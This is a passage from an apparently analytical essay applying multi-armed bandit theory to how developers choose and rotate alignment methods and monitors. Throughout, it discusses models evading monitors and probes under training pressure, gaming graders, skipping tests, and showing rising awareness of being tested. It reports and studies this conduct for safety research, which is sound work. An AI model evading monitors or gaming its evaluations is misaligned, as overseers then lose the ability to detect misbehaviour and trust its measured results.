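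The chooser can't tell the two cases apart during the first 50 rounds, because the payoffs it sees are the same. Each use of the fading arm in those rounds loses 0.5 if the better arm lasts, and each round without it loses 0.5 if the better arm wears out. Splitting the 50 rounds evenly between the two arms loses 12.5 in either case, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. In general, the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least about T/8, so the average loss per round stays at about 1/8 or more however large T is.

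Some alignment methods may well get worse with use, while others get worse over time whether or not they are used. A probe could lose accuracy each time developers include it in the reward. Chain-of-thought monitoring could become less reliable even if nobody trained against it, for example because models came to need less written reasoning, and some monitoring methods do seem to be weakening in frontier models. So the method that works best today is not always the best one to use today. If chain-of-thought monitoring is going to become unreliable anyway, a developer might rely on it while it lasts and save the probe for later, even if the probe works better now. But if the probe would have survived repeated use, the developer has accepted worse detection with no benefit.

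The result describes the worst case and assumes that the chooser knows nothing in advance about the decay. A developer who could estimate how quickly probes degrade, perhaps by training small models against them, could do better, provided that small models were a good guide to large ones. The assumption that payoffs only fall is also doubtful for alignment methods, because developers improve their monitors and some probes for deception worked better on more capable models. A chooser who assumes that payoffs never rise has no reason to retest a method abandoned for poor performance.

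Using one method may also make others less effective. Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, study arms in a network, where using one arm also lowers the payoffs of the arms connected to it. If the arms form separate groups, and using any arm affects its whole group equally, the 2020 algorithm still works without knowing the groups. For arbitrary networks, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn a good strategy. Even when every payoff curve is known, finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly when there are many arms.

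Two monitors built on the same language model might share blind spots, in which case training against one would weaken the other. Holding a detector out of training therefore protects it only if the methods used in training don't share its weaknesses.

### An unlimited supply of new methods

A research field can invent new methods as old ones wear out. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, model a chooser with an unlimited supply of arms. Each new arm's expected payoff is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, and it falls by at most ρ per use. There are always unused arms with payoffs close to 1, so regret is the shortfall from a payoff of 1 in every round. The lowest worst-case regret that any strategy can achieve is of the order of

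$$\max\left(\rho^{1/3}\, T,\ \sqrt{T}\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors.

The strategy that achieves this keeps an arm while its payoff could plausibly still be above 1 − δ, then discards it for good and draws another. Only a fraction δ of new arms are good enough, so finding one takes about 1/δ attempts, and a good arm lasts only about δ/ρ uses. The loss from searching, spread over those uses, is therefore about ρ/δ<sup>2</sup> per round, while using arms that are up to δ below the maximum loses about δ per round. The two losses are equal when δ = ρ<sup>1/3</sup>.

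If each use lowers an arm's payoff by 0.001, then δ is 0.1. The chooser should abandon any arm that has clearly fallen below 0.9, and expect to try about ten new arms for each good one. Reducing the loss per round to a tenth would require methods that last a thousand times longer. Over T rounds, decay stops mattering once ρ is below about 1/T<sup>3/2</sup>, which is one in a million for 10,000 rounds.

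Decay with use makes the problem harder when arms are unlimited, though it hardly did with a limited set. Regret is measured against the best possible payoff, which falls as a limited set of arms wears out but stays at 1 when arms are unlimited, so the chooser must keep searching to stay near 1. The extra regret does not mean that a field would be better off with fewer methods to try.

This is fairly hopeful for alignment research, because a field that keeps inventing methods can maintain a good payoff indefinitely even though every method wears out. But it assumes that new methods are always available and are initially as good, on average, as the old ones were. If new methods share the flaws of old ones, or stop working sooner on more capable models, the payoff the field can maintain will fall. The mathematical model also counts an attempt as one round, whereas developing an alignment method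 may take years.

Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024) limits the total decay or the number of falls, instead of the size of each fall. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Suk and Kim, 2025) gives strategies that achieve the best possible rate without knowing how quickly arms decay. The chooser adds up how far its payoffs have fallen short of 1, and starts again with new arms when the total is too large to be due to chance.

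### The assumption of a fixed curve

In most of these models, the chooser's aims do not affect the payoffs. Payoffs depend on the date under restless decay and on the number of past uses under rested decay. In the ten-round example, the fourth use of method A has a payoff of 0.6 regardless of how long the developer trained the previous models on it or what else the reward encouraged.

Training pressure may well work differently. How much less effective a monitor becomes could depend on how much reward a model can gain by evading it, and on whether the model can find a way to do so. A decay curve measured in one training setup might then be wrong for another, even for the same monitor and the same number of uses. That would limit what a developer could learn by training small models against probes until the probes stop working.

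Suk and Kim come closest to dropping the assumption. They let an adversary set the next payoff of the arm in use after seeing all the chooser's past choices and results. Their bound on total loss depends on V, the amount of change that actually occurs. When starting payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss grows at most like V<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. An adversary therefore does limited damage if it lowers payoffs rarely or only slightly. But if it spoils each good arm soon after the chooser finds it, V can grow in proportion to T, and the bound then allows a substantial loss in every round.

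## Theorems on adversarial payoffs and on opponents that react

A developer who can't predict how a method's payoff will change could make no assumptions about the change and ask what they can guarantee in the worst case. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) does this by letting an adversary set the payoffs. A guarantee against an adversary also covers payoffs that change without anyone's bad intent, for reasons nobody understands. The paper's example is the cost of sending data along different routes in a network.

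An oblivious adversary may know the chooser's strategy but fixes the payoff of every arm in every round before the first round. An adaptive adversary sets each round's payoffs after seeing the chooser's earlier choices. Training pressure seems closer to an adaptive adversary, because what a model learns depends on the methods developers apply to it. However, the main strategy against adaptive adversaries is a modified version of one for oblivious adversaries.

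### Randomising against an adversary

Any deterministic rule fails against an adversary who knows it. Suppose the chooser always uses whichever of two arms has the better record. The adversary can work out in advance which arm the chooser will use in each round, then give that arm a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1. After 100 rounds the chooser's total payoff is 0, but the two arms' payoffs add up to 100, so using one of the arms in every round would have given a total of at least 50.

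A chooser who tosses a coin in each round avoids this. The adversary may know about the coin, but must fix the payoffs without knowing how it will land. On average, the chooser collects half of the two arms' combined payoff, which is at least half of the better arm's payoff.

The algorithm of Auer and colleagues, EXP3, improves on the coin by shifting the probabilities towards arms that have paid well. It gives each arm i a weight w<sub>i</sub>, which starts at 1, and turns the weights into probabilities:

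$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here K is the number of arms, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of exploration. The term γ/K makes the chooser keep trying every arm. Without it, the chooser could stop trying an arm that had low payoffs at first and never see its later, higher payoffs.

The chooser draws an arm at random with these probabilities and receives its payoff x<sub>i</sub>. EXP3 divides this payoff by the probability of having drawn the arm, then uses the result to raise the arm's weight:

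$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{p_i}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\left(\frac{\gamma\, \hat{x}_i}{K}\right)$$

The other weights stay the same. The division corrects for the chooser seeing some arms more often than others. If the chooser picks an arm with probability 0.1 and the arm's payoff is 0.6, its estimated payoff is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Without the division, an arm could build up a large weight just because the chooser used it often.

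For example, with two monitors and a γ of 0.2, each monitor starts with a probability of 0.5. If the chooser draws monitor A and the payoff is 0.8, A's estimate is 1.6, its weight rises to 1.17 and its probability rises to 0.53. If the chooser draws monitor B in the next round and the payoff is again 0.8, B's estimate is 1.71, which is higher than A's was because the chooser was less likely to draw B.

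With the best choice of γ, the expected regret of EXP3 over T rounds is at most

$$2.63\sqrt{TK \ln K}$$

whatever payoffs the adversary fixed. Auer and colleagues also prove that when T is at least K, every strategy has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 for some set of payoffs, so no strategy can have a guarantee that grows much more slowly.

The upper bound applies to regret averaged over the chooser's random draws. In a single run, EXP3's regret could be on the order of T<sup>3/4</sup>, which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. A modified version, EXP3.P, keeps regret close to √T with high probability. This single-run guarantee matters to a developer, who has only one sequence of models.

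### Ten methods and twenty rounds

If a developer has ten alignment methods and trains 20 models, using one method for each, the bound on regret is about 56. Each payoff is at most 1, so regret cannot exceed 20 in any case, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Picking a method uniformly at random for every model, ignoring the results, has a better guarantee. Its average total payoff is at least a tenth of the best method's, so its regret is at most 18. EXP3 would behave much like this anyway, because the recommended γ for 20 rounds is 0.82.

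Some strategy may have a better guarantee than this weak bound, but a simple case limits how much better it could be. If one of the ten methods always has a payoff of 1, the others always have a payoff of 0 and the developer doesn't know which is which, any strategy will waste at least 4.5 rounds on average before finding the good one. The best possible guarantee for ten methods and 20 rounds is therefore a regret between 4.5 and 18.

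The number of rounds that EXP3 needs rises quickly with the number of methods:

| Methods | Rounds before the bound falls below the total possible loss | Rounds before the bound falls to 0.1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 960 |
| 5 | 56 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 160 | 16,000 |

A training run that repeatedly picks one of ten monitors to supply the reward could make 16,000 choices. But the guarantee would apply to measured payoffs, so EXP3 could shift weight towards a monitor that the model had learned to evade. A company that picks a method once per model will never have 960 rounds. A research field makes more choices than a company, but its groups choose separately, and EXP3 requires a known probability for every choice.

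A chooser who sees more in each round needs far fewer rounds. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, gives a bound for a chooser who learns how every arm would have done, including those it didn't use. The bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}}$$

which is 4.8 for ten arms and 20 rounds. A developer could get this much information about methods for checking a finished model, by running all ten on the same model and comparing them with a trustworthy answer. For methods that shape a model during training, the developer would have to train ten models per round.

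These bounds all compare the chooser with the best single arm. As Ortner notes, this comparison means little if every arm has a low total payoff, which can happen when different arms are good at different times. Auer and colleagues have a version of EXP3 with a bound that compares it with sequences of arms instead. With ten arms and a sequence that switches once, this bound falls below the total possible loss only after about 1,500 rounds.

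A chooser who doesn't know whether payoffs come from fixed distributions or from an adversary can use one algorithm for both cases. Ortner describes an algorithm by Auer and Chiang whose regret grows like log T when each arm has a fixed distribution, and like √(TK log T) when an adversary sets the payoffs, using a slightly weaker measure of regret. By contrast, no algorithm can cope with decaying arms when one wears out and another fades. Against an oblivious adversary, a bad choice lowers only that round's payoff, but with an arm that wears out it also reduces what the chooser can collect later.

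### A defence of induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses the same kind of guarantee to defend induction, the practice of expecting past patterns to continue. David Hume had argued that the past success of induction can't justify relying on it in future, because that argument is itself inductive. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, reconstructs Schurz's reply in two steps:

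1. A strategy that weights rival methods of prediction by their past success will do nearly as well as the best of them, whatever happens. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past.
2. Scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, so this strategy currently gives it the most weight.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot but justifies following science only for now, since a rival could do better in future. It also requires science to have a very large lead, because otherwise many rivals with small weights could together outweigh it.

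Someone could similarly defend relying on the alignment methods with the best record, without claiming that the record will continue. But Schurz himself points out that randomised prediction works only if events are independent of the predictor's choice. Weather forecasting meets this condition, but a model's behaviour may well depend on which alignment method its developer uses.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

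Auer and colleagues say their results, including the bound for EXP3, still hold against an adaptive adversary, who knows the outcome of every earlier draw. But Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret then loses much of its meaning. Regret compares the chooser's total payoff with the total another arm would have given if the adversary had still reacted to the chooser's actual choices. Nobody could have obtained that total, because using the other arm from the start would have produced different reactions.

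A chooser can even reduce its regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that whenever the chooser uses a certain arm, the adversary sets every arm's payoff to 0 in the next round. A chooser who always uses that arm has almost no regret, because every arm's payoff is 0 after the first round. Similarly, if a training practice ruined all of a developer's monitors at once, the developer would have no regret about which monitor it used.

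Policy regret avoids this problem. Let v<sub>t</sub>(i<sub>1</sub>, …, i<sub>t</sub>) be the payoff in round t when the chooser has used arms i<sub>1</sub> to i<sub>t</sub>, and let I<sub>t</sub> be the arm it actually used in round t. Then

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(i, \ldots, i) \; - \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(I_1, \ldots, I_t)\right]$$

The first sum is the total payoff the chooser would have received by using arm i in every round, including any effect of that use on later payoffs. The second part is the expected total payoff from the chooser's actual choices. Against an oblivious adversary, past choices have no effect on payoffs, so policy regret equals ordinary regret.

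Suppose a developer has two methods, A and B, which both have a payoff of 0.8 on the first model. If the developer uses A first, the payoff of both methods falls to 0.2 on every later model. If it uses B first, both payoffs stay at 0.8. A developer that starts with A has zero ordinary regret, because the two methods have equal payoffs in every round. Its policy regret is 11.4 after 20 rounds, 59.4 after 100 and 599.4 after 1,000. Learning can't prevent this loss, because the developer makes the choice that causes it before seeing any results.

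Arora and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no strategy can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Any strategy uses some arm y in the first round with probability p > 0. The adversary gives every arm a reward of 1 in the first round. After that, it gives every arm a reward of 0 if the chooser began with y, and 1 otherwise. The chooser's expected loss is p(T − 1), while a chooser who used any other arm throughout would have lost nothing. Policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T, although ordinary regret is zero.

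Randomising gives little protection here, because the adversary could instead punish every first choice except the one the strategy is least likely to make. With ten arms, the probability of that choice is at most 0.1, so policy regret is at least 0.9(T − 1). Over 20 rounds, that is at least 17.1 out of a possible 20.

Milder adversaries can also defeat particular algorithms. Arora and colleagues describe one that calculates the probabilities EXP3 would use and sets each arm's loss equal to its probability. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly among K arms and loses about 1/K per round. A chooser who stayed with one arm would do better in the long run, because as that arm's losses accumulated, the adversary would calculate an ever lower probability for it and its loss would shrink towards zero.

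But staying with one arm is sometimes the worst response. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of one form of misbehaviour and 10% of another, and a second monitor does the reverse. If the developer always uses the same monitor, training may push the model towards the form that this monitor mostly misses, and detection would fall to 10%. If the developer picks a monitor at random each time, the detection rate is 50% for either form. Auer and colleagues prove that a version of EXP3 eventually achieves at least this average payoff, even if the developer doesn't initially know the detection rates. Its policy regret would be negative in this case, because always using either monitor would do worse. But if the model could learn a third form that both monitors missed, mixing them wouldn't help.

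### Opponents with limited memory

The impossibility proof depends on an adversary that reacts to the first choice forever. Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result for an adversary with memory m, whose payoffs depend only on the current choice and the m choices before it. An oblivious adversary has a memory of 0. A penalty for switching arms requires a memory of 1, because the penalty depends on the previous choice.

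A chooser can find out how such an opponent reacts to constant use of an arm by holding that arm for more than m rounds. Arora and colleagues therefore divide the rounds into batches of length τ. The chooser uses the same arm throughout a batch and gives EXP3 only the average payoff at the end, so EXP3 treats the whole batch as one round. Earlier batches can affect payoffs only in the first m rounds of a new one. If R(J) is the algorithm's usual bound on regret over J rounds, and τ is greater than m, policy regret is at most

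$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term is the cost of learning from fewer, larger steps. The second counts the rounds that earlier batches may have affected, and the last allows for an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches leave fewer affected rounds but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, a batch length proportional to T<sup>1/3</sup> balances the two costs, and gives a bound of about

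$$(m+1)\,(7K \ln K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

apart from smaller terms. With ten methods, a memory of 1 and a million rounds, the batches are about 18 rounds long and the bound is about 0.11 per round. For 20 rounds, the formula recommends batches of half a round, which is impossible. The bound doesn't fall below the total possible loss until about 1,300 rounds, or about 10,000 if the memory is 3.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) studies random payoffs that depend on the last M choices. In its hardest case, a chooser must hold an option for M rounds before it can tell from the payoffs whether the option is good, so finding the best of d options can take on the order of d × M rounds. With ten methods and a memory of 3, that is around 30 models. A developer with 20 models who held each method for four of them could try only five methods.

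### What a model carries over from earlier methods

If each round is one model, the length of the opponent's memory, m, depends on how developers make models. If a developer trains every model from scratch, on data that earlier models and methods have not affected, nothing carries over between rounds and m is 0. Each model still adapts to the methods used in its own training, so a training run that chooses among monitors thousands of times faces an opponent whose memory may be as long as the run.

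If the developer instead builds each model from the weights of the previous one, traces of every earlier method may survive. Going back to a version saved before the developer used a harmful method would remove that method's effect on the weights, so keeping such versions gives some protection against the bad first choice in the impossibility proof.

Text is harder to remove. A model trained from scratch may still learn about earlier alignment methods from papers, news and discussions in its training data. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, raised this possibility for chain-of-thought monitoring. The opponent's memory would then extend as far back as the text does and include choices that other companies made and wrote about. Developers could shorten the memory by filtering such text out of the training data, but they would also have to find indirect accounts.

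The influence of old text might fade gradually instead of ending at a fixed point. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, covers opponents of this kind. The opponent's reaction depends on an internal state z, which changes according to

$$z_t = \gamma z_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\phi(\pi_t)$$

where φ(π<sub>t</sub>) describes the chooser's policy in round t, and γ (unrelated to the γ in EXP3) is the share of the old state that survives. After k rounds, the influence of the old state has shrunk by a factor of γ<sup>k</sup>. The algorithm holds each new policy for about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) rounds to let the opponent settle, and ignores the results from nearly all of them. For 20 rounds, that means about 8 rounds if γ is 0.5 and 37 if γ is 0.9, so even moderately persistent text would use up all the rounds. Published text also remains available, and more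 capable models may learn more from it, so its influence may not fade at all.

### Games with hidden states

Arora's main result, from June 2026, extends policy regret to partially observable Markov games. Each round is an episode of several steps, in which the chooser and the opponent both act on a state that each observes only partly. The opponent's behaviour in an episode depends on the chooser's last m policies, including the current one. Under several assumptions, policy regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that this is the best possible rate.

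The algorithm keeps a set of models of the game that fit the data so far, and picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. It holds this policy for a block of episodes and discards the data from the first m − 1, which may still reflect earlier policies. The limit on the number of remaining episodes doubles with each block (2, 4, 8 and so on), but a block ends early if its results contradict the favourable model. Without this check, the algorithm could hold a badly chosen policy for a fixed share of all the episodes. A developer could apply the same idea informally by holding a method long enough to see how models adapt to it, and writing down in advance which results would count against it.

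The assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to alignment. The opponent's reaction must change smoothly with the chooser's policy, and a model that behaved well until a penalty passed some threshold, then switched abruptly to evasion, would violate this. The payoff also depends only on what the chooser observes, so misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the observations does not reduce it. Finding the best policy requires too much computation except in small or specially structured games.

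The guarantees against adversaries may also be more pessimistic than necessary. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns more reward, which may not be what harms the developer most. A theory in which arms have their own interests can account for this, because an arm then lowers the chooser's payoff only when it gains by doing so.

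## Theorems on arms that respond strategically

Braverman and colleagues model a chooser who hires one of several contractors for each job and can't tell how much value the job could have produced. Each contractor is an arm. When the chooser uses arm i in round t, the arm receives a private payoff v<sub>i,t</sub> between 0 and 1, passes on an amount w<sub>i,t</sub> and keeps the rest. The chooser sees only the amount passed on. Each arm knows the chooser's strategy and tries to maximise its own total over all T rounds:

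$$\sum_{t\,:\,I_t = i} \left(v_{i,t} - w_{i,t}\right)$$

An arm that keeps more of its private payoff earns more per job but may get fewer jobs. These payoffs come from fixed distributions, which the arms know and the chooser does not.

### Two arms that share the work

Suppose arm 1 always receives 1, arm 2 always receives 0.8, and the chooser uses EXP3, the randomised algorithm that shifts probability towards arms that have paid well. If the arms compete, arm 1 can pass on slightly more than 0.8, which arm 2 can't match without a loss. EXP3 then comes to use arm 1 almost every time. If both arms pass on nothing, EXP3 uses them about equally often. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring the time EXP3 takes to learn, the totals are roughly:

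| | Arm 1 keeps | Arm 2 keeps | Chooser receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms compete | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Both arms withhold | 500 | 400 | 0 |

Both arms do better by withholding rewards. EXP3 makes this possible because it raises an arm's weight only when the arm gives a reward, so two arms that give none keep equal weights. Its regret is zero because neither arm gave a reward in any round.

Either arm might try to take all the work by passing on a tiny amount. If the arms can see each other's payments, each can deter this by threatening to pass on everything once the other pays anything. A chooser with low regret would then mostly use the more generous arm, so the arm that broke the arrangement would have to pass on nearly everything to keep getting work. Braverman and colleagues prove that, for two arms worth 1 each, an arm gains at most δ + 1 by breaking the arrangement, where δ bounds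 the chooser's regret.

The arms can also manage this when they see only which arm the chooser used. An arm that has fallen behind and is unlikely to get the next job passes on a small amount, while the other passes on nothing. The chooser follows the small payments, which keeps the shares even. An arm that falls too far behind starts passing on everything. For any algorithm with low regret against an adversary, there are cases in which K arms can hold the chooser's total to the order of

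$$\sqrt{KT\delta}$$

With two arms, a million rounds and δ set to about 3,700, the smallest value the proof allows, the small payment is about 0.06, so the chooser collects at most about 0.06 per round. With fewer than about 12,000 rounds, the imbalance that the arms tolerate is larger than the number of rounds, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a developer with 20 models.

Equal sharing is in the best arm's interest only if its lead is small. If the best two of K arms have average payoffs μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub>, the best arm earns μ<sub>1</sub>/K per round by sharing equally and about μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub> by competing. With ten arms, the best two worth 1 and 0.8, the best would earn 0.1 by sharing and 0.2 by competing, so it would compete. Two arms can remove this incentive by sharing unequally. If they are worth 1 and 0.2, the first earns 0.8 by competing but about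 0.83 if it gets five sixths of the rounds and passes on almost nothing. It is an open question whether larger groups can always do the same.

The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no arm can gain much by deviating alone. It doesn't show that arms will reach that equilibrium, or that every equilibrium is bad. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) proves a similar result for arms that lack full information and exchange information only with their neighbours in a network.

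### Demanding the second-best payoff

Braverman and colleagues also give a mechanism that does work:

1. The chooser uses each arm once and treats the amount passed on as a report of the arm's average payoff.
2. It tells the arm with the highest report what the second-highest was, and demands that amount in nearly every remaining round. If the arm ever fails to deliver, the chooser drops it for good.
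3. At the end, it gives the arms some bonus rounds in which they can keep everything. Higher reports earn more of these rounds.

The bonus makes honesty pay. An arm with average payoff μ that reports w gives up w in the first step and gets u + ln w bonus rounds, where u is a constant that keeps this number positive. Its gain is therefore

$$(u + \ln w)\,\mu - w$$

which is highest when w = μ. A higher report would cost more than the extra bonus rounds are worth, and a lower one would lose more than it saved.

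In the two-arm example, arm 1 must pass on 0.8 per round to the chooser. It keeps 0.2 as long as it complies, so it has no reason to stop. Over 1,000 rounds the chooser collects about 795. Arm 2 could lower the amount arm 1 must pass on by reporting less, but it would lose bonus rounds and gain nothing. Each arm has a best strategy whatever the others do, so the chooser doesn't need to predict which equilibrium they will reach.

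In the long run, the chooser is guaranteed roughly the second-best arm's average payoff. No mechanism of this kind can guarantee any fixed share of the gap between the second-best and best arms, because the best arm can always act as if it were only slightly better than its rival. With a single strategic arm, the chooser can't expect any payoff because the arm has no competitor.

The mechanism learns only at the start, so it can fail when payoffs change. Suppose the two arms' payoffs fall from 1 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.5. The chooser still demands 0.8, so arm 1 would lose 0.1 per round by complying, and the chooser ends up dropping it even though it is still the better arm. Braverman and colleagues suggest that a mechanism should ideally keep learning throughout, but they worry that this would let the arms collude again.

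### Honest arms, slips and cheaper bonuses

*Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies arms that act like workers who want as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible. The workers can't see whom the chooser picks, which makes it hard for them to share the work. At least one is honest and never lowers the quality of its output. In this setting, two standard algorithms earn at least the best honest worker's average in the long run, however the others behave. One usually picks the worker with the best record and occasionally tries another at random. The other, UCB, adds a margin for uncertainty to each worker's average and picks the highest. Both keep comparing workers, so they soon switch away from one whose output drops.

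Trying each arm a set number of times and then staying with the best works when payoffs are fixed, but fails when arms respond strategically. A worker, for example, can do well in the trials and slack off afterwards. A developer who validates a method once and then relies on it faces the same risk if models later respond to the method.

Esmaeili and colleagues also show how fragile permanent exclusion is. They test a mechanism similar to that of Braverman and colleagues on workers who are all honest but occasionally slip. If ten equally good workers each slip in 1% of jobs, the chooser drops all of them after about 1,000 jobs on average. In another version by Braverman and colleagues, the chooser judges an arm by its average payment instead of each payment, but the tolerance is very wide unless there are a great many rounds. With two arms and a million rounds, the tolerance is 1.16, which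 is more than any payoff, so the chooser could not demand anything.

*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) gives a later mechanism for arms that can't pass on more than they received. The chooser tries the arms in rotation, drops any that fall clearly behind, and pays bonuses at the end. An arm that holds back more is dropped sooner, so smaller bonuses are enough to make honesty its best strategy. The chooser's shortfall from the second-best average is at most of the order of √(KT log T), compared with T<sup>2/3</sup> for the 2017 mechanism under the same restriction. The new mechanism still assumes that payoffs come from fixed distributions.

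### Alignment methods are not contractors

This theory fits the choice between companies that sell access to language models well, because the providers are separate and each loses business if the customer goes elsewhere. A provider could charge for a large model while running a cheaper one, or pad its answers to bill for more text. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism in which the customer tries each provider, requires the best to match the second-best provider's value for most queries, and rewards compliance with a final period without checks. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives a payment rule for a similar market, under which the price approaches the second-lowest average cost among providers that are good enough.

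A monitor keeps nothing and loses nothing when a developer replaces it. If anything gains from a method's failure, it is the trained model, and the developer faces that same model under every method. If a single firm owned both arms in the earlier example, it could have arm 2 report 0. The chooser would then demand nothing from arm 1, and the firm would keep nearly 1 per round instead of 0.2. The second-best guarantee therefore depends on arm 2 having no stake in arm 1's profits. For the same reason, threatening to replace a monitor with a probe puts no pressure on a model unless the model would fare worse under the probe.

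The theory also assumes that the chooser sees exactly what it receives, so an arm that withholds reward looks bad. But a model that evades a monitor makes the monitor's results look good. A developer who permanently dropped every method with disappointing results might therefore discard monitors that still detect misbehaviour and keep those that the model evades.

Competition might work better between models than between methods. A developer could train several models separately and deploy the one that behaves best. But this would resemble competition between contractors only if the models' behaviour depended on the prospect of deployment and the developer could measure good behaviour reliably.

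### Three senses in which a model could be an adversary

In one sense, a model can act against a method without intending to. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward, whether or not the model represents the monitor or the reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to mark difficult software tests to be skipped, purely out of habit.

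When a model is trained against alignment methods, payoffs depend on which methods the developer has already used, as they do with an adaptive adversary, so policy regret is the right measure. If only the number of times each method has been used matters, the theorems on rested decay also apply. The theorems on strategic arms don't apply, because those arms look ahead, while a training procedure reacts only to rewards it has already received. Announcing that methods will be excluded if they fail therefore has no effect until the developer excludes one.

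A model could also be an adversary by reasoning about how it will be judged and acting accordingly. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that favoured a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in how often the copies used the style measured how far the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's. In a training run for OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, this difference tended to grow from early to late versions, while differences between other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty in two tests also depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded.

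Such a model comes closer to a strategic arm, because it can respond to a rule that the developer has announced but not yet applied. But strategic arms maximise their total over all rounds, whereas a model that seeks only the reward for its current task has no reason to care about later exclusion. *The behavioral selection model* distinguishes such reward-seekers from models that seek lasting influence or some long-term outcome. The threat of exclusion could affect only the latter, because they might give up reward now for later gains.

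Reasoning of this kind could also undermine EXP3, whose guarantee fails if the adversary can respond to the current random draw. A model can do this if it can detect which monitor is in use.

People disagree about how far current models fit this description. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus seems to obey an overpowering urge rather than pursue a goal such as satisfying a user or a grader, because it rarely acts on observations that would matter for that goal. A reply cites the experiments with invented documents as evidence that models do adapt to what they believe graders want. Both views could be right about different models, or about different behaviour in one model. The experiments show that beliefs about graders affected behaviour, but not that those beliefs explain all of it.

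The remaining sense is hardly adversarial. A model may become more capable, which changes payoffs regardless of which method the developer chooses. Theorems on drifting payoffs or an oblivious adversary then apply, and ordinary regret is a meaningful measure. If payoffs only fall, the theorems on restless decay also apply.

| What the model does | Closest theory | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Changes through selection in training | Adaptive adversary, or rested decay | Training favours reward, not harm to the developer |
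| Reasons about how it will be judged | Strategic arms | One model stands behind every arm, and the developer sees only measured payoffs |
| Becomes more capable | Drifting payoffs, or an oblivious adversary | The total amount of change is unknown |

More than one row can apply to the same model. OpenAI found that during o3's training on capability tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Training on other tasks may have caused this rise by selecting for reasoning about how tasks are scored, but to someone who relies on the alignment tests it looks like restless decay, since nobody trained on them. The share doesn't always rise, as Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research measured 16% for GPT-5.6, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These shares are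 also an imperfect measure of how often models recognize a test, because they count only what the models write.

Good behaviour in training can't show which theory applies. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that models can behave identically in training for different reasons and then act very differently in deployment. It also acknowledges that the original account leaves out how models might change their aims by reflecting on them. A developer can learn more by changing what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, announcing rewards and penalties is unlikely to influence it.

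## Theory of when pressure produces improvement and when evasion

A model may respond to a measure by behaving better, but the best-known saying on the subject, Goodhart's law, is pessimistic. It now usually reads "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular in 1997.

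Exams make some students study, so the law has exceptions. Several theories try to explain when pressure on a measure produces real effort and when it only raises scores.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways pressure can break the link between a measure and a goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose each model's test score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The highest score is probably due partly to lucky error, so a developer who picks that model should expect only half of its lead over the average to be real, though it is still the best choice available.

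Extremal failure happens when pressure pushes behaviour into a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a monitor trained on 50-line programs may misjudge the 1,000-line programs that the model learns to write.

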